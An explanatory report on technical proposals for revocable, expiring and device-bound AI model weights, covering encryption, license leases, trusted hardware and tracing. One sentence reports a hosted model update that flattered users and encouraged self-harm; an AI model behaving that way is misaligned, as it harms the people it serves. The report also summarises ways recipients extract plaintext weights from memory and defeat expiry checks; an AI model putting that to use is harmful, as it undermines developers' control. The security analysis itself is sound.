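# Revocable, expiring and hardware-bound model weights: technical proposals and their limits

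## Model weights, copies and what a developer would need to take one back

Revocable, expiring and hardware-bound model weights are proposals for giving someone a working copy of an AI model while keeping some control over it. At present, a developer mostly either keeps the model on its own computers and answers requests over the internet, or gives out the model file, which anyone who has it can run indefinitely. The proposals aim to let recipients run a copy on their own machines that stops working when the developer withdraws permission, when a date passes or when somebody moves it to other hardware.

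One motive is commercial. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model without sending patient data to an outside company, while the model's maker still wants payment. The other motive is safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that people can strip the safeguards from a published model and pass the result on, and that the developer cannot see this happen.

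### What is in the file

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training software sets the weights by running an enormous number of examples through the network and adjusting them to reduce the error when the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The product of that spending is a computer file containing the weights.

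Using a finished model is called inference. The computer turns a prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights layer after layer, turns the result into a word or piece of a word (a token), and starts again for the next one. This doesn't require repeating any of the training. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organization RAND (2024) counted only two things that a person who has the weights still needs. One is computing power, which it estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The other is the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers and connections, which an attacker may be able to infer from the weights. However, Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify, so the groups able to misuse them are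 mainly well-resourced ones.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, such as legal documents or text in a minority language. It costs far less than the original training because it starts from weights that already work. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, with enough data and enough fine-tuning, people can undo the safeguards of any model. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a lock that depends on them has to survive the change. Otherwise the developer has to forbid fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a local copy.

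### Hosted access and open-weight release

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. Users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API without giving them the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many people call these releases "open source", although most leave out the training code and data.

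*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a model can do after launch: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, cut off a user, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues show the difference by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face. Such a site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but it does not affect copies that people have already saved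 or posted elsewhere.

Weights can also become public without the developer deciding to publish them. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. It also observed that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. A lock therefore can't repair an earlier release, and the developer has to apply it before any plaintext (usable, unencrypted) weights leave its control.

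### Keys, encryption and the three states of data

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can restore it. A typical modern key is 32 bytes, while the weights of the largest models run to terabytes. This difference makes encryption look attractive for distributing models, because the developer can post the scrambled file publicly and focus on controlling who gets the key. But a recipient who can read the key can send it to someone else in a text message.

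Keys also make digital signatures possible. The signer signs a message with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. Nobody without the private key can forge it. A developer can sign permissions this way. Chip makers also build signing keys into some processors so that someone elsewhere can check which software a machine is running, which is called attestation.

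Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest sit on a disk, data in transit move across a network, and data in use are in a computer's memory while the processor works on them. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) write in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that cloud systems usually encrypt data at rest and in transit but decrypt them for processing. Their prototype tries to protect data in use as well. It runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in a rented cloud machine, and a key service releases the decryption key only after the machine has shown, by attestation, that it has the right kind of protected hardware.

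In that prototype, the model's owner uses the machine and the cloud company is the outsider. When a developer distributes a model to customers, the person running the model is the one the developer does not fully trust. Encryption at rest and in transit still protects against thieves and eavesdroppers, but not against a recipient whose own processor has to work with the weights.

### Four different aims

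"Taking weights back" can refer to different aims, which need different technical mechanisms. A copy "works" if it gives full-quality answers. Let *f*(*t*, *d*) = 1 if a copy works at time *t* on device *d*, and 0 otherwise.

- Revocation means that the developer can pick a moment *R* after handing the copy over and make *f* zero from then on.
- Expiry means that *f* becomes zero after a date *T* that the developer fixed before the handover.
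- Device binding means that *f* is zero on every device outside a chosen set, which may be one machine or all machines of one type.
- Tracing leaves *f* alone. It means that a developer who comes across a copy, or a service that runs on one, can show that it derives from the developer's model, and perhaps from whose copy.

A scheme can achieve any of these without the others. For example, a program might ask a license server, a computer run by the developer, for permission each time it starts. The developer can then revoke a customer's access at any time. But the permission has no end date, the program runs on any computer, and if all customers have identical files, the developer can't trace a leaked copy to a particular customer.

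An offline demonstration copy that reads the computer's clock and stops after January 31, for example, has expiry without revocation. If the developer learns on January 10 that the recipient is abusing the model, it can only wait three weeks for the copy to stop. A hospital scanner with a decryption key sealed in its chip is an example of binding alone. The model runs only on that scanner, and keeps running for the life of the machine even if the hospital stops paying.

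A developer can trace a leaked copy of a model if each copy carries a different mark. Suppose a developer gives a dozen partners copies with different fingerprints, each a secret prompt to which only that copy gives a particular odd answer. When a copy turns up on a public website, the developer can try the twelve prompts to learn which partner's copy it was, but everyone who downloaded it can go on using it. Bengio and colleagues mention both behavioral marks like these and patterns in the weights themselves, and say that making them survive later changes to the model is an open problem. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) also distinguishes marking from blocking, sorting existing methods for protecting neural networks into "passive verification" and "active locking".

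Developers can combine the aims. A lease is a permission that lapses every week unless the server renews it, and its short expiry dates achieve something close to revocation, even for a machine that goes offline. But all three blocking aims apply only to one particular copy. They make the file useless without deleting it from the recipient's disk, and they work only if the recipient has not meanwhile obtained the plaintext weights, for which *f* equals 1 at all times and on every machine able to run the model.

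### Where a lock can sit

The simplest place to put a permission check is in ordinary software around the model. Cheng and colleagues describe this design to show why it fails. The program takes an input *x* and a permission *p*. If *p* carries a valid signature for *x*, the program returns the model's answer *M*(*x*), and otherwise it returns nothing. Even if the signature cannot be forged, the recipient can remove the check, because it is one branch in a program they can read and edit. Removing it leaves the original model intact. The same weakness affects the content filters that some developers ship alongside open-weight models.

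A lock can instead be part of the weights. Some methods alter the network so that it stays accurate only when the user supplies a secret. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* presents this type of lock as a complement to protected hardware. The hardware guards the running program, and the key limits how useful a leaked file is. Other methods let everybody run the model but try to hide the original weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) defines a weight release scheme as five procedures, for training, running the original, generating a key, releasing, and running the released version. The release procedure uses a private key and the original weights *W* to produce different weights *W*′. The developer publishes *W*′ and keeps *W* private.

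The third place is hardware. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, so the weights can be decrypted only there. In *Confidential computing*, an explainer published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, Attoresi notes that this requires trusting the hardware manufacturer, and that such products generally do not protect effectively against sophisticated physical attacks.

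Finally, the lock can be built into the mathematics of the computation, so that no machine ever holds the weights in readable form. Fully homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but reveals as little as possible about how it works. Cheng and colleagues prove that a strong enough form of obfuscation, if it exists for the models in question, would yield a lock that prevents attackers from extracting the model or forging permissions. They also prove that no lock is perfectly secure against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and can make unlimited permitted queries.

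### Who is trying to break it

Whether a lock works depends on who is trying to break it, and four kinds of attacker account for most cases. A thief has the locked file but no authorized machine or key, perhaps after copying a disk or intercepting a download. An ordinary customer has a working, authorized copy but no special skill, and will use a cracking tool if someone else publishes one. A skilled recipient also has an authorized copy and owns the machine, so they can replace the operating system, read the memory, open the case and attach instruments, with nobody watching and no deadline. A well-funded state can do all of this with large teams and laboratories, and can also put pressure on suppliers and employees.

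RAND's 2024 scale of "operational capacity" is still the usual reference for grading attackers by resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the scale and applies it to the theft of research know-how.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
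| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

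The customer sits at or below OC1 and the state at OC4 or OC5. A thief can be at any grade, but the grade matters little if the weights are well encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. The scale fits the skilled recipient poorly because RAND built it for break-ins at an AI company, where outside attackers start with no access and spend most of their effort reaching the weights. A recipient starts with the file, the machine and permission to run the model. Someone with an OC2 budget may therefore manage at home what would take a much larger operation against a guarded data center. Budgets are also a poor guide to what states can do because, as RAND points out, states reuse the tools they develop, so later attacks cost them much less than the first.

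The chance that someone extracts the plaintext weights also rises with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of extracting them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1.2 percent with a dozen recipients and about 95 percent with three thousand. A single recipient who succeeds can publish the weights for everyone.

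## Why weights that run on a recipient's machine can be copied

The argument against locks on distributed weights has four parts:

1. To run a model in the ordinary way, a computer needs the plaintext weights in its memory.
2. The recipient controls that memory.
3. Copying the weights costs little and loses nothing.
4. Once one recipient publishes a copy, the developer can no longer control who uses the model.

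If all four conditions hold, a developer who gives a model to many people should expect to lose control of it, whatever software comes with the file. Most proposals target one of them. Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the first, trusted execution environments would remove the second, and tracing weakens the fourth by making it risky to leak or use a copy.

### A signature check around the model

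The simplest lock is a signature check, in which a program around the model answers only if the developer has signed a permission for that input. Cheng and colleagues use it as their example of a bad design, and it fails before any question about memory comes up. A hospital using such a program to read scans would send the developer a short code computed from each image, pay, and get back a signature that works for that scan only.

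The hospital can't forge a signature, but a technician there can delete the signature check, change it to accept any signature, or load the weights into a program without the check. The model still works in each case, and a stronger signature wouldn't help because none of these methods requires forging one.

The developer could respond by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only after a valid signature. Deleting the check would then not help the hospital, because the model can't run without the key. But once the hospital pays for a single scan, the program must decrypt the weights to process it, and the plaintext is then on the hospital's own machine.

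Cheng and colleagues conclude that the developer has to tie the check into the model's computation so closely that removing it would ruin the model. Developers could attempt this now by placing checks throughout the network's layers and then scrambling the program's code. This adds almost no overhead when the model runs. However, Cheng and colleagues say that the method has no provable guarantee and that a dedicated reverse engineer could undo it.

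### Plaintext weights in memory

Large models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the software copies the weights into GPU memory when the service starts and leaves them there, unchanged, for as long as it runs. The GPU reads the weights on every pass through the network, so if they were encrypted, it would have to decrypt them each time, which Jain and colleagues consider prohibitively slow. Even Nvidia's recent GPUs with confidential computing, the company's form of trusted execution environment, therefore hold the weights unencrypted, though the hardware restricts which programs may read them.

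Engineers can reduce how much of a model is in plaintext at any one time. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a chip for small devices that keeps the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypts them 64 bytes at a time into a small memory inside the AI processor. Naskar projects that this would reduce the memory's maximum speed by only 1.6 percent. Nobody has built the chip yet, and the projection combines timings from existing hardware with a simplified model of the new design.

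*Amulet* (2025) instead disguises the weights. The GPU computes with the disguised version in ordinary memory, and a protected part of the machine does its own processing once before and once after each run. The paper gives a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. It reports answers nearly as accurate as those from the original weights, with up to 4.8 times the delay of an unprotected GPU. A recipient can copy the disguised weights but can't get useful answers from them without the protected part. Both designs reduce how much hardware must be protected, but they still need some that the recipient cannot read.

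Fully homomorphic encryption would let a model run without plaintext weights, but Cheng and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 and rule it out for full-scale language models today. In practice, then, running a model of that size still requires plaintext weights.

### Reading the weights back out

On an ordinary computer, the owner can give themselves administrator rights, and an administrator can read any program's memory. Naskar tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia board for robots and similar devices. The board's main processor and GPU share one memory. Using administrator rights, and without exploiting a software flaw, Naskar recovered the weights of three small models for images and text, and every byte matched the originals.

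The most detailed evidence comes from forensic work, where the aim was to help investigators. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, start from a self-driving car that has misread a traffic sign and crashed. The car's model has gone on learning since it left the factory, so the manufacturer's copy no longer matches it, and any copy stored in the car may be encrypted. The investigators need the version that was running. Their tool, AiP, works from snapshots of the computer's main memory and its GPU memory, in three stages:

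- It finds the software's own description of the model in main memory, which lists the layers and their sizes.
- It uses this description to sort out the contents of GPU memory, which are otherwise long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins.
- It loads the recovered layers into a new program on the investigator's machine and runs the model there.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on five model designs, each under six versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most popular neural network frameworks. AiP recovered all the weights in all 30 cases, and each rebuilt model matched the original's accuracy exactly. Recovery took between 74 seconds and just under six hours. The largest model had only about 95 million weights, far fewer than current language models have, but size explained little of the recovery time. Under one version of TensorFlow, that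 model and another with 34 times fewer weights both took about 2.7 hours.

AiP recovers the weights and the layout, which are not always enough to run a model whose maker has written custom code for some layers. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented a follow-up tool, ZEN, in *Achieving Zen* at a security conference in February 2026. ZEN also recovers the code, identifies the published model the unknown one was built on, and patches the published version until it behaves like the recovered one. The researchers tested ZEN on seven well-known models and 14 customized versions of them, and it got all 21 running again. When they tried to move the customized models using only the weights and layout, in a standard exchange format, they succeeded with one of the 14.

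The largest model in the ZEN test was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The evidence for this model is weaker than for the image models. Meta has not released the training data, so the researchers read the output for 100 text samples and judged whether it made sense. According to the paper, once the software has loaded a model and its code, they "exist decrypted in memory", and encrypting the stored file no longer protects them.

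Both tools need a complete snapshot of memory, which recipients can take on their own machines, and both require the model to run in a standard framework. A developer could instead ship its own nonstandard framework. Someone would then have to work out how that framework arranges a model in memory before either tool would work. That would take skill and time, but only once for each new framework, and the person who did it could share the result.

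Scrambling the arrangement of the weights has a similar weakness. Jain and colleagues built software that shuffles the weights in GPU memory so that a raw snapshot doesn't show which numbers belong together. They designed it for companies that rent computers in somebody else's data center and worry about other tenants or people with access to the building. That worry is reasonable, because in an earlier attack they describe, called Hermes, someone who only watched the traffic between the main processor and the GPU could rebuild a network without any loss. But they call their aim "cost imposition, not secrecy", and they exclude attackers who control the operating system. The machine has to keep a map of where it put the weights, and a recipient running the model on their own computer can find that map because they control the operating system.

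Trusted hardware is the main attempt to take this control away from the recipient. It would stop AiP and ZEN as long as it kept them from getting a snapshot. Oygenblik and colleagues note that AiP would still work on the protected memory if someone captured it. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who can physically probe a GPU may be able to read plaintext from its memory even with confidential computing switched on.

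### The cost of a copy

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Uploading it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about 67 minutes. At 16 bits per weight, the file is four times larger and the upload takes about four and a half hours. Either version fits on a portable drive. The copy is identical to the original, and whoever receives it can copy it again without loss.

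A company that guards weights in its own data center can make them harder to copy out by limiting outbound bandwidth. At 1 megabit per second, the 500-gigabyte file would take 46 days to transfer, and somebody might notice. A developer that has handed over the weights cannot limit the recipient's internet connection or stop the recipient from carrying out a disk. None of the main proposals makes plaintext weights hard to copy. Device binding makes only the locked file useless on other machines.

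The 4-bit version in this example is quantized, meaning its weights are rounded to take up less space. Rounding lowers quality somewhat, but a rounded copy can still be very good, as a leak from the French company Mistral showed in early 2024. According to The Decoder, an anonymous user posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who tried the model found that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most tests. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes chief executive Arthur Mensch, who blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said the copy was quantized and watermarked.

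### One leak among many recipients

Mistral had given that model to selected customers, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 companies, and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 percent, and the developer should expect about five leaks. To reduce the chance of any leak to 5 percent, each company's chance would have to be about one in 20,000.

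This calculation wrongly assumes that the companies are independent and equally likely to leak. One careless company with a 50 percent chance of leaking matters more than a hundred careful ones. If all the copies use the same lock, one published cracking tool raises the probability of a leak at every company at once. A strong lock might instead defeat all the companies, and then their number would hardly matter. The 99 percent figure is best read as a warning about relying on every company to behave well.

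After a leak, the developer can stop sending new versions to the customer responsible and go to court, but it can't recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues add that the developer of a public model can't make users install a safer update either. Other people also start changing the model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

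The fourth part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, partly because it assumes that whoever extracts the weights will publish them. A spy agency or a competitor may prefer to keep them private. The developer then loses control over one dangerous or expensive copy, but everyone else still needs permission to use the model. This isn't the same as a public release, though it may be bad enough, particularly if the worry is about states obtaining the weights.

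Tracing also helps a little. Tse and colleagues list watermarks in the weights that should identify a copy even after someone has modified it, and methods for identifying the base model of a variant. Customers have more reason to guard their copy if they know a leak could be traced to them, so marking can make leaks less likely. It can also help a developer act against a business that openly runs a stolen model, but it does little against someone who runs one in private. Mistral's watermark may have helped the company find the customer, but people kept using the model.

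### One more layer of defense

*Preventing AI Misuse*, discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, reviewed four methods that make a model's accuracy depend on a secret key, for instance by encrypting the weights or by training the model on images scrambled with the key. A critic replied in the comments that all four must at some point put "the decrypted weights in the memory of an untrusted device", along with the key, and that by default the user could read them there. The critic asked how this improved on encrypting the weights whenever the model is not in use, and suggested trusted execution environments instead, but warned against relying on them to stop nation states.

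One method uses weights that work only on images scrambled with a key, so there are no decrypted weights. But the device still needs the key to scramble each new image, so a user who can read the key can run the model anywhere.

The author accepted most of the objection and answered that the goal was "another layer of defence". The four methods were meant to hinder people who had obtained a model illegitimately, and the author had never expected them to hide the weights from authorized users. The author thought a state or a large company could probably get around them, but a rogue hacker group might not have the knowledge or the money. If fewer parties could misuse a model, governments could regulate those parties more easily. The author agreed that trusted hardware was preferable where available, but gave the example of a self-driving car that lacks it to save money and can't wait for a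 distant server to answer.

The extra layer protects well against thieves who have no key, but much less well against authorized recipients. If a more capable recipient publishes the plaintext weights, a hacker group needs no skill of its own to get them. The layer therefore helps only to the extent that it makes that first leak less likely.

How much a lock helps depends on the number of recipients. Suppose each company has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the weights, and a lock that stops nine out of ten leaks cuts this to 0.05 percent. With 1,000 companies, the chance of at least one leak falls from 99 percent to about 39 percent. With 50 companies, it falls from 22 percent to about 2.5 percent. The same lock could therefore be a sensible precaution for a small group of partners but a poor basis for a wide release.

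Delay also has some value. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If a lock holds for a year, competitors may by then be giving away an equally good model, in which case the developer loses little income when the lock breaks. The safety case for delay is weaker, because a year gives other people time to prepare for a dangerous capability but doesn't make the leaked model any less dangerous.

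## License servers, leases and expiry dates

A license server is the easiest access control to add to a model because it needs no special hardware. The developer distributes encrypted weights and sends the decryption key only to customers with a current license. Once a customer has decrypted the weights, the developer relies on its own software on the customer's machine to stop running the model when the license ends.

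### From encrypted file to running model

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an encrypted file format that extends Safetensors, a common format for open-weight models. A model file contains hundreds of tensors, which are tables of weights. The software encrypts each tensor with its own random data key. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the data keys under a master key and stores the wrapped keys at the front of the file.

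Wrapping lets the developer change the master key without encrypting the whole model again. For a model with 32 billion weights, the wrapped keys and related information take up only 178 kilobytes, while the weights take up more than 60 gigabytes. The developer can therefore prepare a copy with a different master key for each customer with little extra work. But changing the master key doesn't revoke old copies, because someone who kept an old file and its master key can still open it.

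A full licensing system would then work like this:

1. The client, meaning the developer's program on the recipient's machine, proves which customer it belongs to, for instance by signing a message with that customer's private key.
2. The license server checks the customer's record and returns the master key with a signed lease.
3. The client unwraps the data keys, decrypts the weights into memory and starts answering prompts.
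4. The client asks for a new lease before or when the old one ends.
5. If the server refuses, or if the lease and any grace period run out, the client stops and erases the weights and keys from memory.

Zhu and colleagues built the encryption and loading software but assume that someone else provides a trustworthy key server. Their format can carry two sets of rules about who may open the model. The client checks one set, but a recipient could remove that check by modifying the client. The server checks the other set using information that the recipient's machine sends about itself. Without attestation, the recipient could falsify that information.

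In tests by Zhu and colleagues, encryption raised the loading time of a 32-billion-weight model from 8 seconds to 112 in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Once loaded, the model produced 42.9 tokens per second, compared with 43.1 without encryption. The speed hardly changed because the software decrypts each table of weights once and then keeps the plaintext in memory. The researchers therefore claim protection only against an attacker who has the file but not the keys.

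Erasing the weights when a lease ends is difficult, even for an honest client. In a 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, an app developer described trying to keep decrypted weights off the disk. The model gave correct answers when loaded straight from memory but ran far more slowly. To get full speed, the developer had to write the decrypted model to a temporary folder, prepare it from there and then delete the files. The Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for protected hardware, requires clients to erase their key when a lease lapses. However, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* warns that a status change in the software does not prove that the client erased the key.

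### Intel's and Apple's versions

Intel's Security Add-on for OpenVINO, its toolkit for running models, came close to the full system. The developer encrypted the model and wrote each customer a license limited by time or number of runs, such as the 30-day license for a face-detection model in the OpenVINO documentation. When the customer's software tried to load the model, the add-on contacted a license service over the internet and allowed loading only if the license was valid.

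Intel no longer develops the add-on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project as archived and last changed in October 2024. The OpenVINO security guide names the add-on as the main security measure. It also says that OpenVINO itself does not encrypt or decrypt models, and suggests third-party tools.

Apple still offers model encryption in Core ML, its software for running models inside apps. In Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020), an engineer explains that the model stays encrypted on its way to the device and on disk, and is decrypted only in memory. When an app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it on the device, so the app never needs to fetch it again.

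Apple's system therefore checks permission once and has no lease to renew. The talk mentions no expiry date and no way to withdraw a stored key. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, still gives instructions for using the system. In a 2026 forum thread, *Core ML RIP?*, an Apple engineer confirmed that the company supports Core ML but recommended a newer framework, Core AI, for generative models.

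### Two meanings of expiry

A license that "expires on Friday" may mean that nobody can open the model after Friday, or that a model already running will stop on Friday. The server can prevent the model from being opened by withholding the key, provided the recipient has not kept it from an earlier session, but it relies on the client to stop a model that is already running.

Streaming companies have to choose whether an expired license stops a film that is already playing. Axinom's *license configuration*, a guide from a video-protection company, explains that with Apple's FairPlay and Microsoft's PlayReady, the film continues unless the streaming company has asked for "real-time expiration". This matters little for a film, which ends within a few hours. But a model server can run for months without a restart, so if the license is checked only at loading, the model could keep running for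 months after the license expires.

Even the refusal to open a model may depend on the client, because a customer who has stored a license for offline use can open the file without contacting the server. Microsoft's *License and Policies* requires a PlayReady client to compare its own clock with the license's expiry date and reject the license if that date has passed. In the guide's example, a subscription service issues a new license each month after the customer pays. The service can withhold the next license without the client's help, but it relies on the client to stop using the current one when it expires.

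Nvidia uses leases for software that lets several virtual machines (software imitations of computers) share a GPU. If a virtual machine has no license, Nvidia first reduces its performance. After 24 hours, programs that use the GPU for general computing stop working. This is expiry in the second sense, since it affects work already under way. A model developer could copy this gradual approach, which gives a lawful customer time to notice a problem before the model stops.

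### Clocks, offline machines and snapshots

A client can't enforce an expiry date unless it has the correct date, and the owner of an ordinary computer can set its clock to any date. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* says that if someone set the clock back, a client in the company's older Windows Media system could delete the license or disable it until someone corrected the clock. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* also recommends giving each license a start date, which limits how far back a cheater can usefully set the clock.

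PlayReady has stricter rules. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks*, a client may handle expiring licenses only if it has a clock that resists tampering. This can be a hardware clock set by an approved time service, or a clock that the client regularly checks to make sure it has moved forward. Microsoft can impose this requirement on companies that want to build PlayReady into their products, but a model developer can't impose it on a customer's existing server.

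A client with an internet connection can compare its clock with the license server's. Nvidia refuses a license if the two differ by more than ten minutes, partly to stop people from setting their clocks back. Its documentation lists machines that failed to adjust for daylight saving time as a common cause of these refusals, so the rule also locks out customers who have done nothing wrong.

For machines with no connection, Nvidia offers a license file tied to a single machine. Customers can also run a license server inside their own data center, cut off from Nvidia. In recent versions, the file that sets up such a server expires three years after the customer downloads it. Nvidia has no direct way to make a disconnected server stop issuing leases before then. Short leases between the server and the customer's machines don't solve this problem if the customer controls both.

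Some computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own clock. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) proposes using this clock to limit how long someone can use a digital identity key without renewing permission. Changing the computer's date would not affect the limit. But the clock is guaranteed to advance only while the chip has power, so it may count only the hours the computer is on. If a computer is on for two hours a day, a 30-day (720-hour) lease could last almost a year.

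Virtual machines create another problem because their owner can save a snapshot and restore it later. If a license allows 1,000 runs and the client keeps count inside the virtual machine, restoring an early snapshot also restores the earlier count, along with any record of the latest known time. The count has to be stored outside the snapshot, such as on the license server or in a hardware chip.

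*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) shows how hardware could enforce a license without an internet connection. The proposal licenses the use of AI chips, but a developer could apply the same idea to models. Each license has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has used before. It saves the number in secure storage and adds an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a processor works. The allowance falls as the chip runs. Reusing an old license adds no cycles, and changing the date has no effect. However, the allowance has no expiry date, so a recipient could save it for later.

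### How long a revoked copy keeps running

Suppose a lease lasts *L* hours and the client requests a new one only when the old one expires. If the client can't reach the server, it may keep running for a grace period of *G* hours. A client that follows these rules can therefore run for at most *L* + *G* hours after revocation. With a 24-hour lease and a 72-hour grace period, that is 96 hours.

The client reaches 96 hours only if it renewed its lease just before the revocation and then lost its connection. If it stays connected, it requests a new lease within 24 hours, receives a refusal and stops, provided the developer has limited the grace period to cases where the server does not respond. A recipient who expects a refusal can avoid it by disconnecting the machine.

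Lawful customers need the grace period when the license server fails. If an outage begins just before a customer's lease ends, the model can run only for the *G* hours of grace. The table compares several settings, including one based on a video-streaming example in Axinom's *license renewal*, which schedules renewal after 180 seconds and allows 20 more seconds.

| Lease | Grace period | Longest run after revocation | Outage that every lawful user can survive |
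|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 24 hours | None | 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 72 hours |
| 30 days | 7 days | 37 days | 7 days |

A client can't distinguish a failed server from a network cable that the recipient has unplugged, so any grace period for customers in an outage also helps someone whose license the developer has revoked. Earlier renewal narrows the gap between the last two columns. If the client renews every *r* hours and receives a full new lease each time, every lawful user can survive an outage of *L* − *r* + *G* hours. With a 24-hour lease and 72 hours of grace, hourly renewal raises that from 72 hours, the figure for renewal only at expiry, to 95, while the longest run after revocation stays at 96 hours.

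Key servers sometimes fail. In July 2025, an app developer reported on Apple's forum that Core ML could no longer fetch the key for an encrypted model (*ML models failed to decrypt and load*). Another team replied that the same error had affected all its users but was gone by the next day. Apple had said in 2020 that devices store the key after first use, so it is unclear why the error affected everyone. The first developer considered issuing a new key, but this would have helped existing users only after they updated the app.

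If all customers had 24-hour leases with no grace period, a 24-hour outage would stop all of them. A six-hour outage would stop about a quarter, assuming their renewal times were spread evenly over the day. With a 72-hour grace period, neither outage would stop anyone. Backup servers also reduce the risk, and unlike a grace period, they don't give revoked customers more time. Nvidia lets customers link up to nine license servers so that another takes over when one fails.

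Google's Widevine, another system for protecting video, has a setting for how long playback may continue while the license server is failing. According to Microsoft's *Media Services v3 with Widevine license template overview*, a value of zero means no limit, so a developer who enters zero to remove the grace period would make it endless instead.

The right lease length depends on why the developer might revoke a license. If a hospital uses a model to read scans, losing it during an outage may do more harm than letting a customer who hasn't paid use it for four more days. But four days is a long time if the developer has discovered that the customer is using the model to attack computer networks.

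### Which attackers it stops

Encryption prevents a thief who copies only the encrypted weights from running the model, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A thief who takes a whole machine with a stored key or an active lease may be able to run it, though a lease limits how long if the client still enforces it. Licensing also prevents most ordinary customers from using the model after their subscription lapses, until someone publishes the decrypted weights or a client without the license check.

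A lease doesn't stop a skilled recipient or a state with an authorized copy from using the weights after it expires. They can save the key or copy the weights from memory in the first hour, so shortening the lease from 30 days to one day hardly helps. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem and proposes sending keys only to approved code inside a trusted execution environment, which requires suitable hardware.

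A license server gives the developer much better control over what the recipient has not yet received. The developer can refuse to send a revoked customer the next version of the model, corrections to the current one or technical help. It can also encrypt each new version under a new key, so the old key cannot open it. Apple's 2020 talk also described a service through which devices periodically downloaded new models without an app update. A developer can use such a service to send new versions only to paying customers, while others keep the old one.

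Withholding updates hurts a customer more the faster the old version loses its value. A model that detects new malware may need updates every few weeks, while one that transcribes speech in a quiet office may remain useful for years. The developer also has to know whom to cut off. A customer who secretly extracts the weights and keeps paying will receive each new version and can extract that too.

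## What copy protection has achieved for films, games and models in phone apps

Film studios and game publishers have sold locked copies to customers they couldn't trust for decades, and people have broken most of the locks. Many companies still pay for new ones, which suggests that a lock can be worth something even if it eventually fails. Its value can come from three separate effects:

- Delay is the time between a product's release and the first public break.
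- Inconvenience is the trouble of finding and using an unlocked copy after the break.
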